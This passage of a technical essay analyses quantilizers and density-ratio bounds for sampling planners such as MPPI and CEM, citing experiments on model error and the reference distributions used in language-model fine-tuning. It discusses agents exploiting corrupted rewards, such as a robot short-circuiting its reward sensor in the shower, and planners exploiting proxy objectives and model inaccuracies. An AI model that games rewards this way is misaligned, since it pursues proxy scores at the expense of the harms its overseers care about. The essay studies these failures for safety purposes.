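The worst case is a penalty concentrated on the state where the ratio is largest, and it makes the bound exact. A quantilal policy therefore maximises

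$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)R_p(s) \;-\; \eta \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how many units of proxy reward one unit of hidden penalty is worth.

The number of decisions no longer appears in the bound. In the quarry example, an agent that selects at each junction ignores the factor of 1,000 that builds up over three turnings. A quantilal policy counts that factor directly, because the quarry is a state and the ratio compares how much time the policy and the reference each spend there. If the largest ratio is at most 10, the policy's expected hidden penalty is at most ten times the reference's, however long it runs.

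The optimal policy differs in form from an ordinary quantilizer. If the agent could choose any visit frequencies, it would draw states from the top fraction of those the reference visits. Real dynamics rule most frequencies out, because a car can't split its time between two distant places without also spending time on the road between them. The best policy has to satisfy both the ratio limit and the dynamics. With geometric discounting, one fixed rule for each state is enough, as in ordinary MDPs, but the rule may have to randomise, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do.

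Computing such a policy is not much harder than ordinary planning. Linear programming finds the best achievable value in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, and a policy that attains it can also be computed in polynomial time. It is harder to meet the requirement that the designer know all the transition probabilities and how often the trusted policy visits each state, whereas MPPI and CEM usually work with continuous states and an approximate model. The bound also requires the penalty to depend on the state alone. If harm depends on how the car got there, the state has to include the relevant history, which can make the number of states impractically large.

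### Choosing among states with corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a related problem in which the agent observes the wrong reward in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there. They measure performance by regret, defined here as how much less true reward the agent gets per step, on average, than an agent that knows the true rewards. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.

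Their simplest quantilising agent explores every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Let $\alpha$ be the largest possible share of corrupt states. They assume that good states are plentiful, so that at least a share $1 - \delta$ of all states passes the threshold. The random choice then hits a corrupt state with probability at most $\alpha/(1-\delta)$, and otherwise earns at least $\delta$ per step. The regret is therefore at most

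$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1-\delta}\right),$$

which is smallest at $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{\alpha}$, where it equals $1 - (1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the threshold is 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1, because it goes to the corrupt state whenever that state looks best.

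This bound does not weaken with time, since the agent selects once and then stays where it is. It requires strong assumptions, namely that the environment has no traps and that the agent can remain in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues say the second typically fails outside simple problems.

The result also depends on what the agent randomises over. In one example, a single action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1, and many other actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. A soft-max rule, which weights actions exponentially by their value, ends up in the corrupt state almost all the time because so many actions lead there. A quantilising agent that randomises over the two states picks each with equal probability and has a regret of about one half. MPPI weights candidate plans by a soft-max, so it is also sensitive to how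 many candidates lead to the same state.

If the agent cannot stay in one state, it has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues explain that choosing at random from the high-reward policies gives no good guarantee, because many routes may pass through one corrupt state. Most of the high-reward policies may then earn their reward there, and a random choice among them only changes the route to that state. Their general agent avoids this by grouping the rewarding states into non-overlapping sets, assigning a policy to each set, and choosing a policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. If the sets contain $n_\delta$ states in total and at most $m$ states are corrupt, the regret is at most $1 - \delta(1 - m/n_\delta)$. The procedure must first estimate the value of every stationary policy, and they present it as a theoretical definition unsuited to practical use.

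## What experiments show about planning harder

A planner can plan harder by running more inner iterations, drawing more candidates or lowering its temperature. In the calculations above, extra iterations and lower temperatures loosen the bounds on the hidden cost $C$. The benefit depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is accurate, a plan that it predicts will score better on the proxy $J$ actually does. But a learned model contains errors, and a more thorough search may find plans that score well because of them.

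### Convergence with an accurate model

The most precise results are for quadratic costs. In *CoVO-MPC*, Yi, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied how fast sampling planners converge. Fazlyab and colleagues summarise the result as follows: when the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, MPPI converges at least linearly, which means each update removes at least a fixed share of the remaining error.

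The earlier formula for a single control explains that share. For a cost with curvature $a$, sampling variance $\sigma^2$ and temperature $\tau$, let $s = a\sigma^2/\tau$. One exact update leaves a fraction $1/(1+s)$ of the distance to the optimum, and $K$ updates leave $1/(1+s)^K$. A plan with many controls has one such $s$ for each principal direction of the cost, and it converges most slowly along the flattest direction.

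CoVO-MPC chooses the covariance that makes this convergence fastest. In the form that Ito, Honda and Wasa (2026) tested in *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, the variance in each direction is proportional to one over the square root of the curvature, and the volume of the search stays the same. Suppose one direction is 100 times as curved as another, and equal variance gives them $s = 10$ and $s = 0.1$. After ten updates, 39 percent of the error in the flatter direction remains. The CoVO-MPC covariance changes the values to 3.2 and 0.32, and 6 percent of that error remains after ten updates.

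Fazlyab and colleagues note that the same proof does not extend to general nonlinear systems. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, add that earlier convergence results do not guarantee stability once the planner controls a real system and replans.

Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*, treat nonlinear systems, and ask how far MPPI's answer lies from the true minimum of the cost. They multiply the sampling width by a factor $\beta$ and both the covariance and the temperature by $\beta^2$. As $\beta$ shrinks, they prove,

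$$\|\mu_\beta - u^*\| = O(\beta^2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\mu_\beta) - J(u^*) = O(\beta^4),$$

where $\mu_\beta$ is the exact MPPI solution and $u^*$ the best plan. Once the width is small, halving it cuts the error in the controls to about a quarter and the excess cost to about a sixteenth.

The algorithm behind this result narrows the search on a fixed schedule. In their two-step test problem, Homburger and colleagues multiply the width by 0.71 at each of ten iterations, which halves $\beta^2$. The error therefore also roughly halves at each iteration, so convergence is again linear.

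The proof requires a smooth cost, no constraints, a single global minimum with positive curvature around it, and exact expectations. The planner in the proof keeps the correction for a fixed base distribution, so with exact expectations its average covers every possible plan, including those in a distant valley where no candidate has landed. A real batch drawn around the last plan may contain nothing from that valley. In that case, narrowing the search only locates the wrong minimum more precisely.

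Because covariance and temperature shrink together, the pull toward the fixed base becomes a quadratic cost on control effort with constant weight. The planner converges to the minimum of $J$ plus this cost, which need not be close to zero control. If that minimum involves a harm that $J$ omits, better convergence leads to the harm more reliably.

For a smooth problem, more sampling may also be a poor use of computing time. Homburger and colleagues estimate that automatic differentiation computes a gradient with about as much computation as three simulations, and Newton-type methods can converge faster near the optimum.

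### More candidates cannot replace a wider search

Even if a planner converges on a single planning problem, it may not keep the system stable when the problem changes 40 times a second. Ito and colleagues analyse this case for linear systems with quadratic costs, assuming infinitely many candidates and one update per replanning step. They choose the terminal cost so that an exact planner would stabilise the system at any horizon, which means any instability must come from the MPPI update.

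Along each principal direction, the update moves the shifted last plan a fraction $\kappa = s/(1+s)$ of the way to the best plan for the current state. If the search is very narrow, $\kappa$ is close to zero and the planner nearly repeats its old plan, whatever state it observes. An unstable system then behaves as if it were uncontrolled. Ito and colleagues prove that such a system needs a sampling variance above some threshold, even with infinitely many candidates.

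They tested this on an inverted pendulum on a cart. If left alone, a small tilt grows by 8 percent per time step, or tenfold in 30 steps. They calculated a threshold variance of 0.033 for the linearised system, then ran the nonlinear system for 1,000 steps from a tilt of 0.05 radians, with ten random seeds per setting. MPPI dropped the pendulum in all ten runs when the variance was 0.032 or less, and in none when it was 0.1 or more. The results were the same with 64, 256 and 1,024 candidates.

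Keeping a new plan close to the last one is therefore not safe in itself. The last plan was made for a state the pendulum has already left, and staying near it makes the pendulum fall over. A planner has to move away from a trusted reference to respond to what it observes.

CoVO-MPC's covariance made this problem worse, raising the threshold tenfold to 0.33, because it narrows the search in the directions where the cost function curves most sharply. Sampling equally in all directions had corrected the old plan most strongly in those directions.

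Widening the search has a price, which Ito and colleagues measure by the effective sample size as a share of the batch. This share is at most

$$\prod_i \sqrt{1 - \kappa_i^2}.$$

If a plan has ten directions and each update covers half the distance in all of them, at most 24 percent of the candidates effectively count. If each update covers 90 percent of the distance, at most one in 4,000 does. Lowering the temperature does not avoid this limit, because the correction and the limit both depend on variance and temperature only through their ratio. In the exact calculation, lowering the temperature tenfold has the same effect as raising the variance tenfold.

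More inner iterations can move the plan just as far while keeping a larger effective share, by an argument derived here. Ten updates that each cover a tenth of the remaining distance cover 65 percent of it, and each can keep an effective share of up to 95 percent in the ten-direction example, whereas a single update that covers 65 percent can keep at most 6 percent. For small $s$, $K$ updates move the plan about as far as one update at $K$ times the variance, so three inner iterations should lower the pendulum's threshold from 0.033 to about 0.011. Ito and colleagues did not test this prediction.

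An ablation by Watson and Peters is consistent with this. Their planners normally update the covariance and mostly performed worse over 20 seeds when it was fixed. They suggest that a fixed covariance needs either greedier updates, as in MPPI, or more iterations per time step. When they let MPPI update its covariance, MPPI quickly lost the spread it needed to keep searching.

Ito and colleagues' own remedy is to compute the first few controls of each plan directly, from a local approximation of the cost, and to sample only the rest. They call it SS-MPPI. On a simulated four-legged robot told to walk at 0.5 metres per second for 12 seconds, they compared it with the other planners at a variance of 1, using five seeds:

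| Planner | Distance, 16 candidates | Maximum pitch, 16 candidates | Distance, 1,024 candidates | Maximum pitch, 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 2.56 m | 10.4° | 3.85 m | 4.7° |
| CoVO-MPC | 2.56 m | 9.3° | 4.01 m | 3.5° |
| SS-MPPI | 4.77 m | 5.0° | 4.68 m | 2.2° |
| Whole plan computed, no sampling | 3.45 m | 4.0° | 3.45 m | 4.0° |

When the search was already wide enough, each fourfold increase in candidates added about 0.4 metres to MPPI's distance. At variances of 0.1 or less, MPPI stood still or fell. SS-MPPI gained no distance from the larger batch, though its pitch improved. It simulated 257 trajectories per step even with 16 candidates. The control in the last row shows that sampling part of the plan worked better than computing all of it from the local approximation.

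Other changes to the planner can replace some of the extra candidates and iterations. Sacks and Boots train a neural network that uses a small batch of candidates to imitate the updates of an MPPI controller with many more. In simulation, the network could outperform ordinary MPPI with the same small batch. In Fazlyab and colleagues' obstacle field, one iteration with a non-Gaussian sampling distribution brought the average cost to 24.3, nearly as low as with five iterations of MPPI.

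### How the last plan traps the search

A warm-started planner can also fail when its variance is large enough for stability. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora (2024), in *Biased-MPPI*, drove a wheeled robot toward a goal at about 2 metres per second and threw a box in front of it when it was halfway there. A motion-capture system located the box, and the planner used 300 candidates and a horizon of 5 seconds. Its cost included a penalty of 100 for every time step within half a metre of the box.

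Ordinary MPPI hit the box in six of ten runs. The cost function penalised collisions correctly, but all the candidates were variations on driving ahead and all of them collided, so MPPI favoured those that spent the least time in collision. When Trevisan and Alonso-Mora replaced one candidate in each batch with a plan to brake, the robot had no collisions in ten runs. Chance would produce such a difference about one time in a hundred.

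Sampling a bigger batch is an inefficient way to find a plan that avoids the box. Suppose that avoiding it requires five successive controls to differ from the old plan by at least 1.5 standard deviations, all in the same direction. One candidate in 750,000 meets this requirement. A batch of 300 contains such a candidate 0.04 percent of the time, and a batch of 300,000 contains one only a third of the time.

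The same problem appeared with two simulated boats at a crossing. Both start from rest, and each predicts that the other will keep its current speed of zero, so each plans to cross first. When the other boat starts to move, all the candidates still lie close to that plan, and the planner cannot switch to giving way. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora added four simple manoeuvres to the batch: go slowly, go fast, brake, and head for the goal. With these, the boats had no collisions and broke no right-of-way rules in 50 crossings, at any batch size. With ordinary MPPI, they had several collisions and broke the rules several times.

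A harder test put four boats in a narrow Amsterdam canal, with random starting points and goals. With 50 candidates, ordinary MPPI had 16 collisions in 50 runs. The planner with added manoeuvres was instead so cautious that the boats blocked one another in 10 runs. Using more candidates nearly eliminated the blockages, but a few collisions could then occur. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora explain that the added manoeuvres have less influence as the number of ordinary candidates grows.

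The KL penalty in the MPPI update gives the size of this effect. One braking plan among $N$ candidates makes up $1/N$ of the sampling distribution, so putting all the weight on it incurs a penalty of $\tau \log N$. That is $3.9\tau$ with 50 candidates and $6.9\tau$ with 1,000. A designer who adds one cautious plan to every batch and later uses a faster computer to sample more candidates would have to add more cautious plans to keep their influence constant.

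These experiments all measure harms that the planner's own cost function penalises. They show that a planner can fail to avoid such a harm because it searches too little or in the wrong place, and that better candidate plans help it avoid the harm.

### Planning harder with a learned model

Researchers have long reported a different failure with learned models, in which a plan can score well because the model is wrong about it. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) observe in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* that trajectory optimisation often exploits the model's inaccuracies.

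Their remedy uses a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to remove artificial noise from its input. They train it on the same trajectories as the model. For Gaussian noise with variance $\nu^2$, the best possible denoiser moves a noisy trajectory $x$ by

$$\nu^2\, \nabla \log p_\nu(x),$$

where $p_\nu$ is the density of noisy training trajectories. The correction points toward more familiar behaviour and is typically large for trajectories unlike any in the data, so it can steer the planner back to where the model has evidence. Boney and colleagues report better planning with gradient-based and gradient-free optimisers, and rapid early learning on several motor control tasks.

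This remedy targets errors in the model. If the training data include cars passing too close to cyclists, the autoencoder does not steer the planner away from such plans, because they resemble the training data.

To tell whether extra planning helps, an experiment has to record the predicted return and the real return at several levels of effort. A simple calculation, derived here, shows why one without the other is not enough. Suppose the planner draws $N$ candidates and executes the one with the best predicted return. Real returns vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 1, and the model makes errors of one of two kinds:

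- Every prediction has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1.
- Predictions are exact except for one candidate in 1,000, whose predicted return is 10 above average while its real return is only average.

The table gives the average improvement over a randomly chosen candidate.

| Candidates | Small errors: predicted | Small errors: real | Rare large errors: predicted | Rare large errors: real |
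|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

When the model has small errors everywhere, the planner always overestimates its return, but more planning still improves the real return. When the model has rare large errors, the real return peaks and then falls to that of a random plan, while the predicted return keeps rising. At 100 candidates the two models perform similarly, and the one with rare errors does better. Testing only at that budget would not reveal how they perform at 10,000.

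More inner iterations can have the same effect with fewer candidates. If a batch contains a plan whose score is much too high, CEM or MPPI gives that plan extra weight and samples the next batch closer to it. Whether the planner settles near that plan depends on how many neighbouring plans share the error.

Experiments with deliberately imperfect models offer some evidence between the two extremes. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora simulated 50 swing-ups of a pendulum whose physical parameters differed at random from those in the planner's model. MPPI with suggestions from three conventional controllers had lower costs than plain MPPI at every batch size they tried. However, these parameter errors are smooth and modest, unlike the isolated errors a neural network can make far from its training data.

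In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, the planner seemed to lose nothing by discarding its old plan. A planner that loses nothing this way can start every search from a distribution that someone has checked.

### How strongly typical settings select

The factor $q^K$ gives a rough comparison of how hard different planners select in one replanning step. CEM has an explicit elite fraction $q$. For MPPI, the effective sample size divided by the batch size plays a similar role, because this ratio is exactly $q$ when a fraction $q$ of the candidates have equal weight and the rest have none.

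The first row below uses the settings quoted earlier from *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*. The second row is for Trevisan and Alonso-Mora's wheeled robot, whose planner adjusts its temperature so that roughly 5 to 10 of its 300 candidates have significant weight. The last two rows are for Ito and colleagues' four-legged robot under MPPI with a variance of 0.1, first without and then with the terminal cost they add for stability.

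| Planner | Effective share $q$ | Updates per step $K$ | $q^K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM in a learned latent space | 1/30 | 15 | $7 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| MPPI, wheeled robot | 1/60 to 1/30 | 1 | 0.017 to 0.033 |
| MPPI, four-legged robot, no terminal cost | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 |
| MPPI, four-legged robot, terminal cost | 0.012 | 1 | 0.012 |

These numbers describe idealised selection without a refit, not measured risks. For MPPI, $1/q$ is the average density ratio among the reweighted plans, and the largest ratio can be much higher.

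The last two rows show that changing the cost function can make selection about 50 times as strong at the same temperature and covariance. A designer who adds a cost term after tuning the temperature therefore also changes how far the planner moves in each update.

The warm start also means that the wheeled robot's row understates the effect. With a horizon of 50, a control can pass through 50 updates before the robot executes it, and at $q = 1/30$ the idealised factor over those updates is about $10^{-74}$.

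### The measurement that is missing

None of the MPPI experiments above measures a harm omitted from the planner's objective. Carey compared proxy scores with true performance, but for trained policies that do not replan. The claim that this harm grows with the number of updates since the last trusted reference therefore rests on calculation.

An experimenter could test it directly in a simulator by choosing a reference distribution, such as recorded human driving, and a harm that the simulator can measure but $J$ omits. Trevisan and Alonso-Mora's box test would be such an experiment if the experimenters removed the collision term from the planner's cost but still counted collisions.

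At selected replanning steps, the experimenter would save the state and draw complete plans from both the reference and the planner's current distribution. Running both sets from that state in the accurate simulator would give the ratio of their hidden costs. Both sets should start from the same state because even the reference would look harmful if it started in a dangerous place the planner had already driven into. A separate count of harm over whole trips would include the effect of reaching such places.

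Four versions of the planner would separate the causes:

| Starting plan | How the planner selects | Prediction for the hidden-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | One random elite, one iteration | At most $1/q$ |
| Fixed reference | Exact selection, $K$ rounds | At most $1/q^K$ |
| Fixed reference | Gaussian refit, $K$ rounds | Can exceed $1/q^K$ |
| Shifted last plan | Gaussian refit, $K$ rounds | Can keep growing across replanning steps |

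The second version is practical only for small $K$, because exact selection discards almost every draw. The experimenter would repeat the others for several values of $K$, $N$ and $\tau$, and log the predicted and real proxy costs alongside the hidden cost. Comparing these costs would also show whether a rise in harm comes from the model's errors or from what the proxy omits.

Testing for rare harms is feasible but takes many simulated plans. If the reference causes harm once in 1,000 plans, 10,000 simulated plans produce about 10 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. If the planner caused harm ten times as often, its own 10,000 plans would include roughly 100 harmful ones. For a harm a hundred times rarer, each setting would need a million plans. A graded measure, such as the smallest distance to a cyclist, would then reveal the drift much sooner than a count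 of collisions.

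## Planners held to a learned or demonstrated reference

A planner can start each search from its last plan while measuring departure from a different distribution. The original MPPI did this with a base distribution centred on zero control. The same method works for any reference $\pi_0$ whose density the planner can compute, such as a model of how people drive.

### Searching in one place and measuring from another

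Let $\pi$ be the distribution that produces the candidates, usually a Gaussian around the shifted last plan. The target is the reference reweighted by cost:

$$\rho_0(u) = \frac{\pi_0(u)\, e^{-J(u)/\tau}}{Z_0}, \qquad Z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{-J(u)/\tau}\big].$$

The corrected weight is then

$$w_i \propto e^{-J(u^{(i)})/\tau}\; \frac{\pi_0(u^{(i)})}{\pi(u^{(i)})}.$$

Trevisan and Alonso-Mora start from this general weight. If the search produces a plan ten times as often as the reference does, the second factor divides that plan's weight by ten.

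The limit on the density ratio takes one line, derived here. If the proxy cost has range $R$ and minimum $J_{\min}$, then $e^{-J/\tau}$ is at most $e^{-J_{\min}/\tau}$, and its average $Z_0$ is at least $e^{-(J_{\min}+R)/\tau}$. Therefore

$$\frac{\rho_0(u)}{\pi_0(u)} = \frac{e^{-J(u)/\tau}}{Z_0} \le e^{R/\tau}.$$

The sampling distribution $\pi$ does not appear in this bound. However many times the planner repeats the search, within one planning call or over an hour of driving, the target at each step makes no plan more than $e^{R/\tau}$ times as likely as the reference does. A random draw from $\rho_0$ has expected hidden cost at most $e^{R/\tau}k$, where $k$ is the reference's expected hidden cost. These factors can still multiply over a series of decisions in which each leads to the next, and quantilal control addresses this problem.

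A better limit is available when a few plans are extremely expensive. Because the exponential is convex, $Z_0$ is at least $e^{-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[J]/\tau}$, so the ratio is also at most

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[J] - J_{\min}}{\tau}\right).$$

If plans from the reference cost 6 on average and no plan costs less than 2, a temperature of 1.74 caps the ratio at 10. A designer can therefore choose the cap and derive the temperature from it, but the average cost changes with the state, so the planner has to re-estimate it at each step.

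CEM allows the same correction. The planner sorts its candidates by cost and, starting from the lowest cost, adds up their normalised ratios $\pi_0/\pi$ until the total reaches $q$. It then draws one of the candidates included in that total, with probability proportional to its ratio. With enough candidates, this is a quantilizer for $\pi_0$, whatever distribution the search used.

### How the limit fails in practice

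The limit applies to $\rho_0$, but a Gaussian fitted to $\rho_0$ can have an unbounded density ratio to the reference, for the same reasons as CEM's refit. The guarantee still holds if the planner uses the Gaussian only to decide where to search next and executes a random draw from the weighted candidates. Executing the mean of the candidates loses the guarantee, as it does with CEM's elites.

The estimate also becomes unreliable when the search and the reference barely overlap. Suppose the reference for a single control is a standard normal distribution, all plans cost the same, and earlier searches have left the sampling distribution centred on 6 with standard deviation 1. The target is then the reference itself. But the lowest of 1,000 candidates lie around 3, and the correction puts most of the weight on them because they are the least implausible under the reference. The planner therefore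 almost always executes a control near 3, a value that draws from the reference exceed only about once in 740. Dividing the weights by their total hides the problem, but it can be detected from the undivided ratios $\pi_0/\pi$, which should average about 1 over a batch and in this example usually average below 0.02.

Drawing a fixed share $f$ of the candidates from the reference prevents this failure. The sampling density is then at least $f\pi_0$ everywhere, so the ratio of $\pi_0$ to the sampling density is at most $1/f$. If a tenth of the candidates come from the reference, the ratio is at most 10. The expected hidden cost of a weighted draw then stays within $e^{R/\tau}k$, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the batch grows.

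A planner with a strict cap gains little from warm-starting with its last plan. If no plan may become more than $M$ times as likely as it is under the reference, and all $N$ candidates come from the reference, the effective sample size is at least about $N/M$. This is because the effective share of candidates equals one divided by the average of $\rho_0/\pi_0$ under $\rho_0$, and that average cannot exceed $M$. With $M = 10$ and 300 candidates, the effective sample size is at least about 30. The warm start saves a lot of computing only when $M$ is in the hundreds or thousands, and a cap that loose gives only a weak guarantee.

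### Planning within a model of demonstrated actions

The planner that Carey counts as a rediscovery of quantilization, from Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch's *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017), keeps its actions close to those in a dataset. This is meant to avoid errors in the learned model, which can be trusted only for actions like those it was trained on. A second network, the latent action prior, is trained to generate segments of ten successive actions from a code of eight numbers. Codes typical of a standard Gaussian produce segments that resemble the training data. The planner searches over codes instead of actions, using the gradient of the predicted reward.

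The experiments used a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target or push an object to one. The training data were recordings of the arm moving under smooth random torques, 500 for the basic arm and 5,000 for the pushing task. For each of 100 random targets, the planner produced a sequence of actions, which the arm then executed without corrections.

The planners predicted similar rewards under all the models, but the real rewards differed widely. In the pushing task, planners using the comparison models found plans in which the object moved without contact or the arm passed through it. Mishra and colleagues' model with the latent action prior had the best real performance and the smallest gap between predicted and real reward. Searching over actions directly produced jagged torques unlike anything in the data.

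This is strong evidence that a reference helps against model error, but the method is not a quantilizer. The planner picks the best code it can find instead of drawing at random from a top fraction, and the objective has no penalty on the code. The planner can therefore choose a code far outside the region that the Gaussian normally produces, and only the network's tendency to produce plausible segments limits the result. The method has no finite density-ratio bound.

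This planner would be easy to turn into a quantilizer. It would draw codes from the Gaussian, decode them into actions, score those with the learned model, and execute one of the top fraction $q$ at random. No action could then be more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the network's distribution, which may differ from the demonstrators' distribution. For example, a network trained on harmless driving can blend a left turn and a right turn into a collision. The hidden cost $k$ in the guarantee should therefore be estimated from the network's own samples.

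The reference would also have to be trustworthy. Random torques are an adequate reference for an arm in an empty simulator, but they would be a poor standard of safe behaviour near people.

Diffusion models, which generate a plan by removing noise in many small steps, offer another way to stay near the data. Li and Chen describe guided planning with such a model as alternating between a step toward the data distribution and a step that improves the objective. Each search starts from pure noise and does not use the last plan, so the reference stays fixed while the system runs. The size of the improvement steps is a tuning parameter, and the procedure does not cap the density ratio of the finished plan.

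### Learned samplers and suggested plans

In *Variational Inference MPC using Normalizing Flows and Out-of-Distribution Projection*, Power and Berenson (2022) use a learned reference to find good plans faster. They train a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into control sequences, given the start, the goal and a compressed description of the obstacles. Their planner, FlowMPPI, draws half its candidates around its last plan and half from the flow.

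FlowMPPI adds a penalty to the flow's candidates that grows with their distance from the last plan, measured in the flow's noise space, although a flow would suit the general weight well because its density can be computed exactly. The flow is also a poor check on hidden harm, because its training uses no demonstrations and each step makes it more likely to produce control sequences that score well on $J$. After training, the flow is a fixed distribution, but it still depends on the proxy $J$ and shares its omissions.

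The flow can fail in environments unlike those it was trained on. Power and Berenson therefore adjust the compressed description of the obstacles to be more like those from training, while keeping plans that score well in the real environment. They trained the flow on spherical obstacles, then flew a simulated quadrotor through four rooms with narrow openings and up a stairway reconstructed from real scans. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the quadrotor reached its goal without a collision. Improved CEM is the planner developed by Pinneri and colleagues.

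| Planner | Rooms, 256 candidates | Rooms, 1,024 candidates | Scanned stairway |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Improved CEM | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| FlowMPPI | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| FlowMPPI with projection | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The projection clearly helps the planner avoid obstacles, which its cost function penalises by 10,000 per time step in collision. It limits how unfamiliar the description of the environment can be, but not the plan. It could even work against a safety reference, because it preserves the features of the scene that matter for $J$ and may discard the rest. If $J$ ignores cyclists, the projected description can lose a cyclist, and a model of careful drivers would then produce a plan suited to an empty road.

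Trevisan and Alonso-Mora add suggested plans, such as braking, to each batch. They start from the general weight and remove the factor $\pi_0/\pi$, which causes numerical trouble and is hard to handle when the candidates come from several sources. To cancel it, they add $\tau\log(\pi_0/\pi)$ to the cost. The weights return to $e^{-J/\tau}$, and the KL penalty is now measured from the sampling distribution. They note that this creates a bias toward whatever the planner samples, which can be harmful.

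A suggested braking plan therefore gives the planner a good option without limiting the others. A dangerous variation of the last plan still gets more weight than braking if it scores better on $J$. To turn the suggestions into a reference, a designer would have to spread each one into a distribution with a known density and restore the factor that Trevisan and Alonso-Mora removed.

### Policies that learn from the planner

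Many recent systems combine a planner with a policy, a network that outputs actions directly from the state. The policy supplies candidates to the planner and then learns from the result, so each improves the other. If the policy is also the reference, the reference changes as the policy learns.

de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement*, show both halves of this arrangement clearly. Their planner uses sequential Monte Carlo, which simulates a set of possible futures one action at a time and periodically copies the promising ones over the poor ones. At every action, it multiplies a future's weight by the ratio of the policy's probability to the search's probability. This is the general weight applied step by step, with the current policy as $\pi_0$.

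The planner also limits the search itself. In each state, the search draws actions from a distribution whose KL divergence from the policy is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of what it would be if the search always took the best-looking action. The limit is therefore looser when the policy rarely takes that action. If the policy takes it once in 1,000 times, the full divergence is $\log 1000 = 6.9$, and $\alpha = 0.1$ allows 0.69. The search can then take the action 16 percent of the time, about 165 times as often as the policy does.

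Between planning calls, the policy learns to imitate the improved behaviour and becomes the next reference. de Vries and colleagues note that repeating this recovers a locally optimal policy for the original objective, with no penalty left, which suits their aim of higher reward. In their experiments on games and simulated robots, over 30 seeds, $\alpha = 0.1$ clearly beat $\alpha = 0$ when the planner simulated only four futures at once, and the advantage shrank with larger budgets.

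*A KL-Regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gómez, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025; also ICML 2026) penalises the policy for diverging from the planner, rather than the reverse. In its method, PO-MPC, the planner runs eight MPPI iterations from the shifted last plan and takes 24 of its 512 candidates from the policy. A second network learns to imitate the planner's recorded action distributions. Training then maximises the policy's predicted return minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from that second network. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the policy update of TD-MPC2, and with only the KL term it is essentially that of BMPC, an earlier method that trains the policy purely to imitate the planner.

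The method was tested on 21 simulated tasks with humanoid and dog-like bodies. The table gives the mean final score over three runs for three of these tasks, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Method | Dog, trot | Dog, run | Humanoid, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 738 ± 488 | 611 ± 76 | 480 ± 60 |
| BMPC | 931 ± 11 | 740 ± 107 | 529 ± 90 |
| PO-MPC, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 959 ± 12 | 709 ± 66 | 581 ± 90 |
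| PO-MPC, $\lambda = 1$ | 946 ± 11 | 720 ± 132 | 554 ± 101 |
| PO-MPC, $\lambda = 9$ | 959 ± 18 | 703 ± 166 | 548 ± 22 |

Keeping the policy near the planner generally helped, but many of the intervals overlap, so the table gives little evidence about which value of $\lambda$ is best. Serra-Gómez and colleagues found that how the second network imitates the planner also matters. Covering all the planner's past behaviour helped on a stair-climbing task that needs exploration, while a version that concentrates on the most common behaviour did better on a balancing task that needs precision.

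None of this holds the planner to a fixed reference. The planner moves toward low $J$, the second network follows the planner, and the policy follows the second network but is also trained for higher return. PO-MPC's training runs last a million steps, and a simple model, derived here, shows how quickly such a chain can drift. Suppose each round of training replaces 1 percent of the policy's behaviour with the planner's, and the planner can make an action at most ten times as likely as it is under the policy. The probability of a rare action can then grow by up to 9 percent per round, reaching ten times its original value after 27 rounds and about 5,500 times after 100.

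One practical advantage of a slow reference over a warm start is that people have time to check it. They can test every update to a policy that changes once a day, which would be hopeless for a fast controller. Designers can also stop training before deployment, which makes the policy a fixed reference whose hidden cost they can measure.

### Two references in language-model training

Fine-tuning of language models often uses both kinds of reference at once. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses clipping to discourage departure from the model that wrote the latest batch of responses, and that model changes with every batch. With clipping at 1.2, the incentive to make a response more likely disappears once its probability has grown by a factor of 1.2 within a batch. Fifty such increases multiply its probability by about 9,100.

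Developers therefore commonly add a separate penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a fixed model, usually the one they had before reinforcement learning began. If $r$ is the reward for a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the fixed model, the best distribution under this objective is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}.$$

This has the same form as $\rho_0$. A reward with range $R$ gives a density ratio of at most $e^{R/\beta}$ at the optimum, after any number of updates. Clipping limits each step, while the fixed model determines where training ends up. Basic MPPI has a counterpart to clipping but not to the fixed model.

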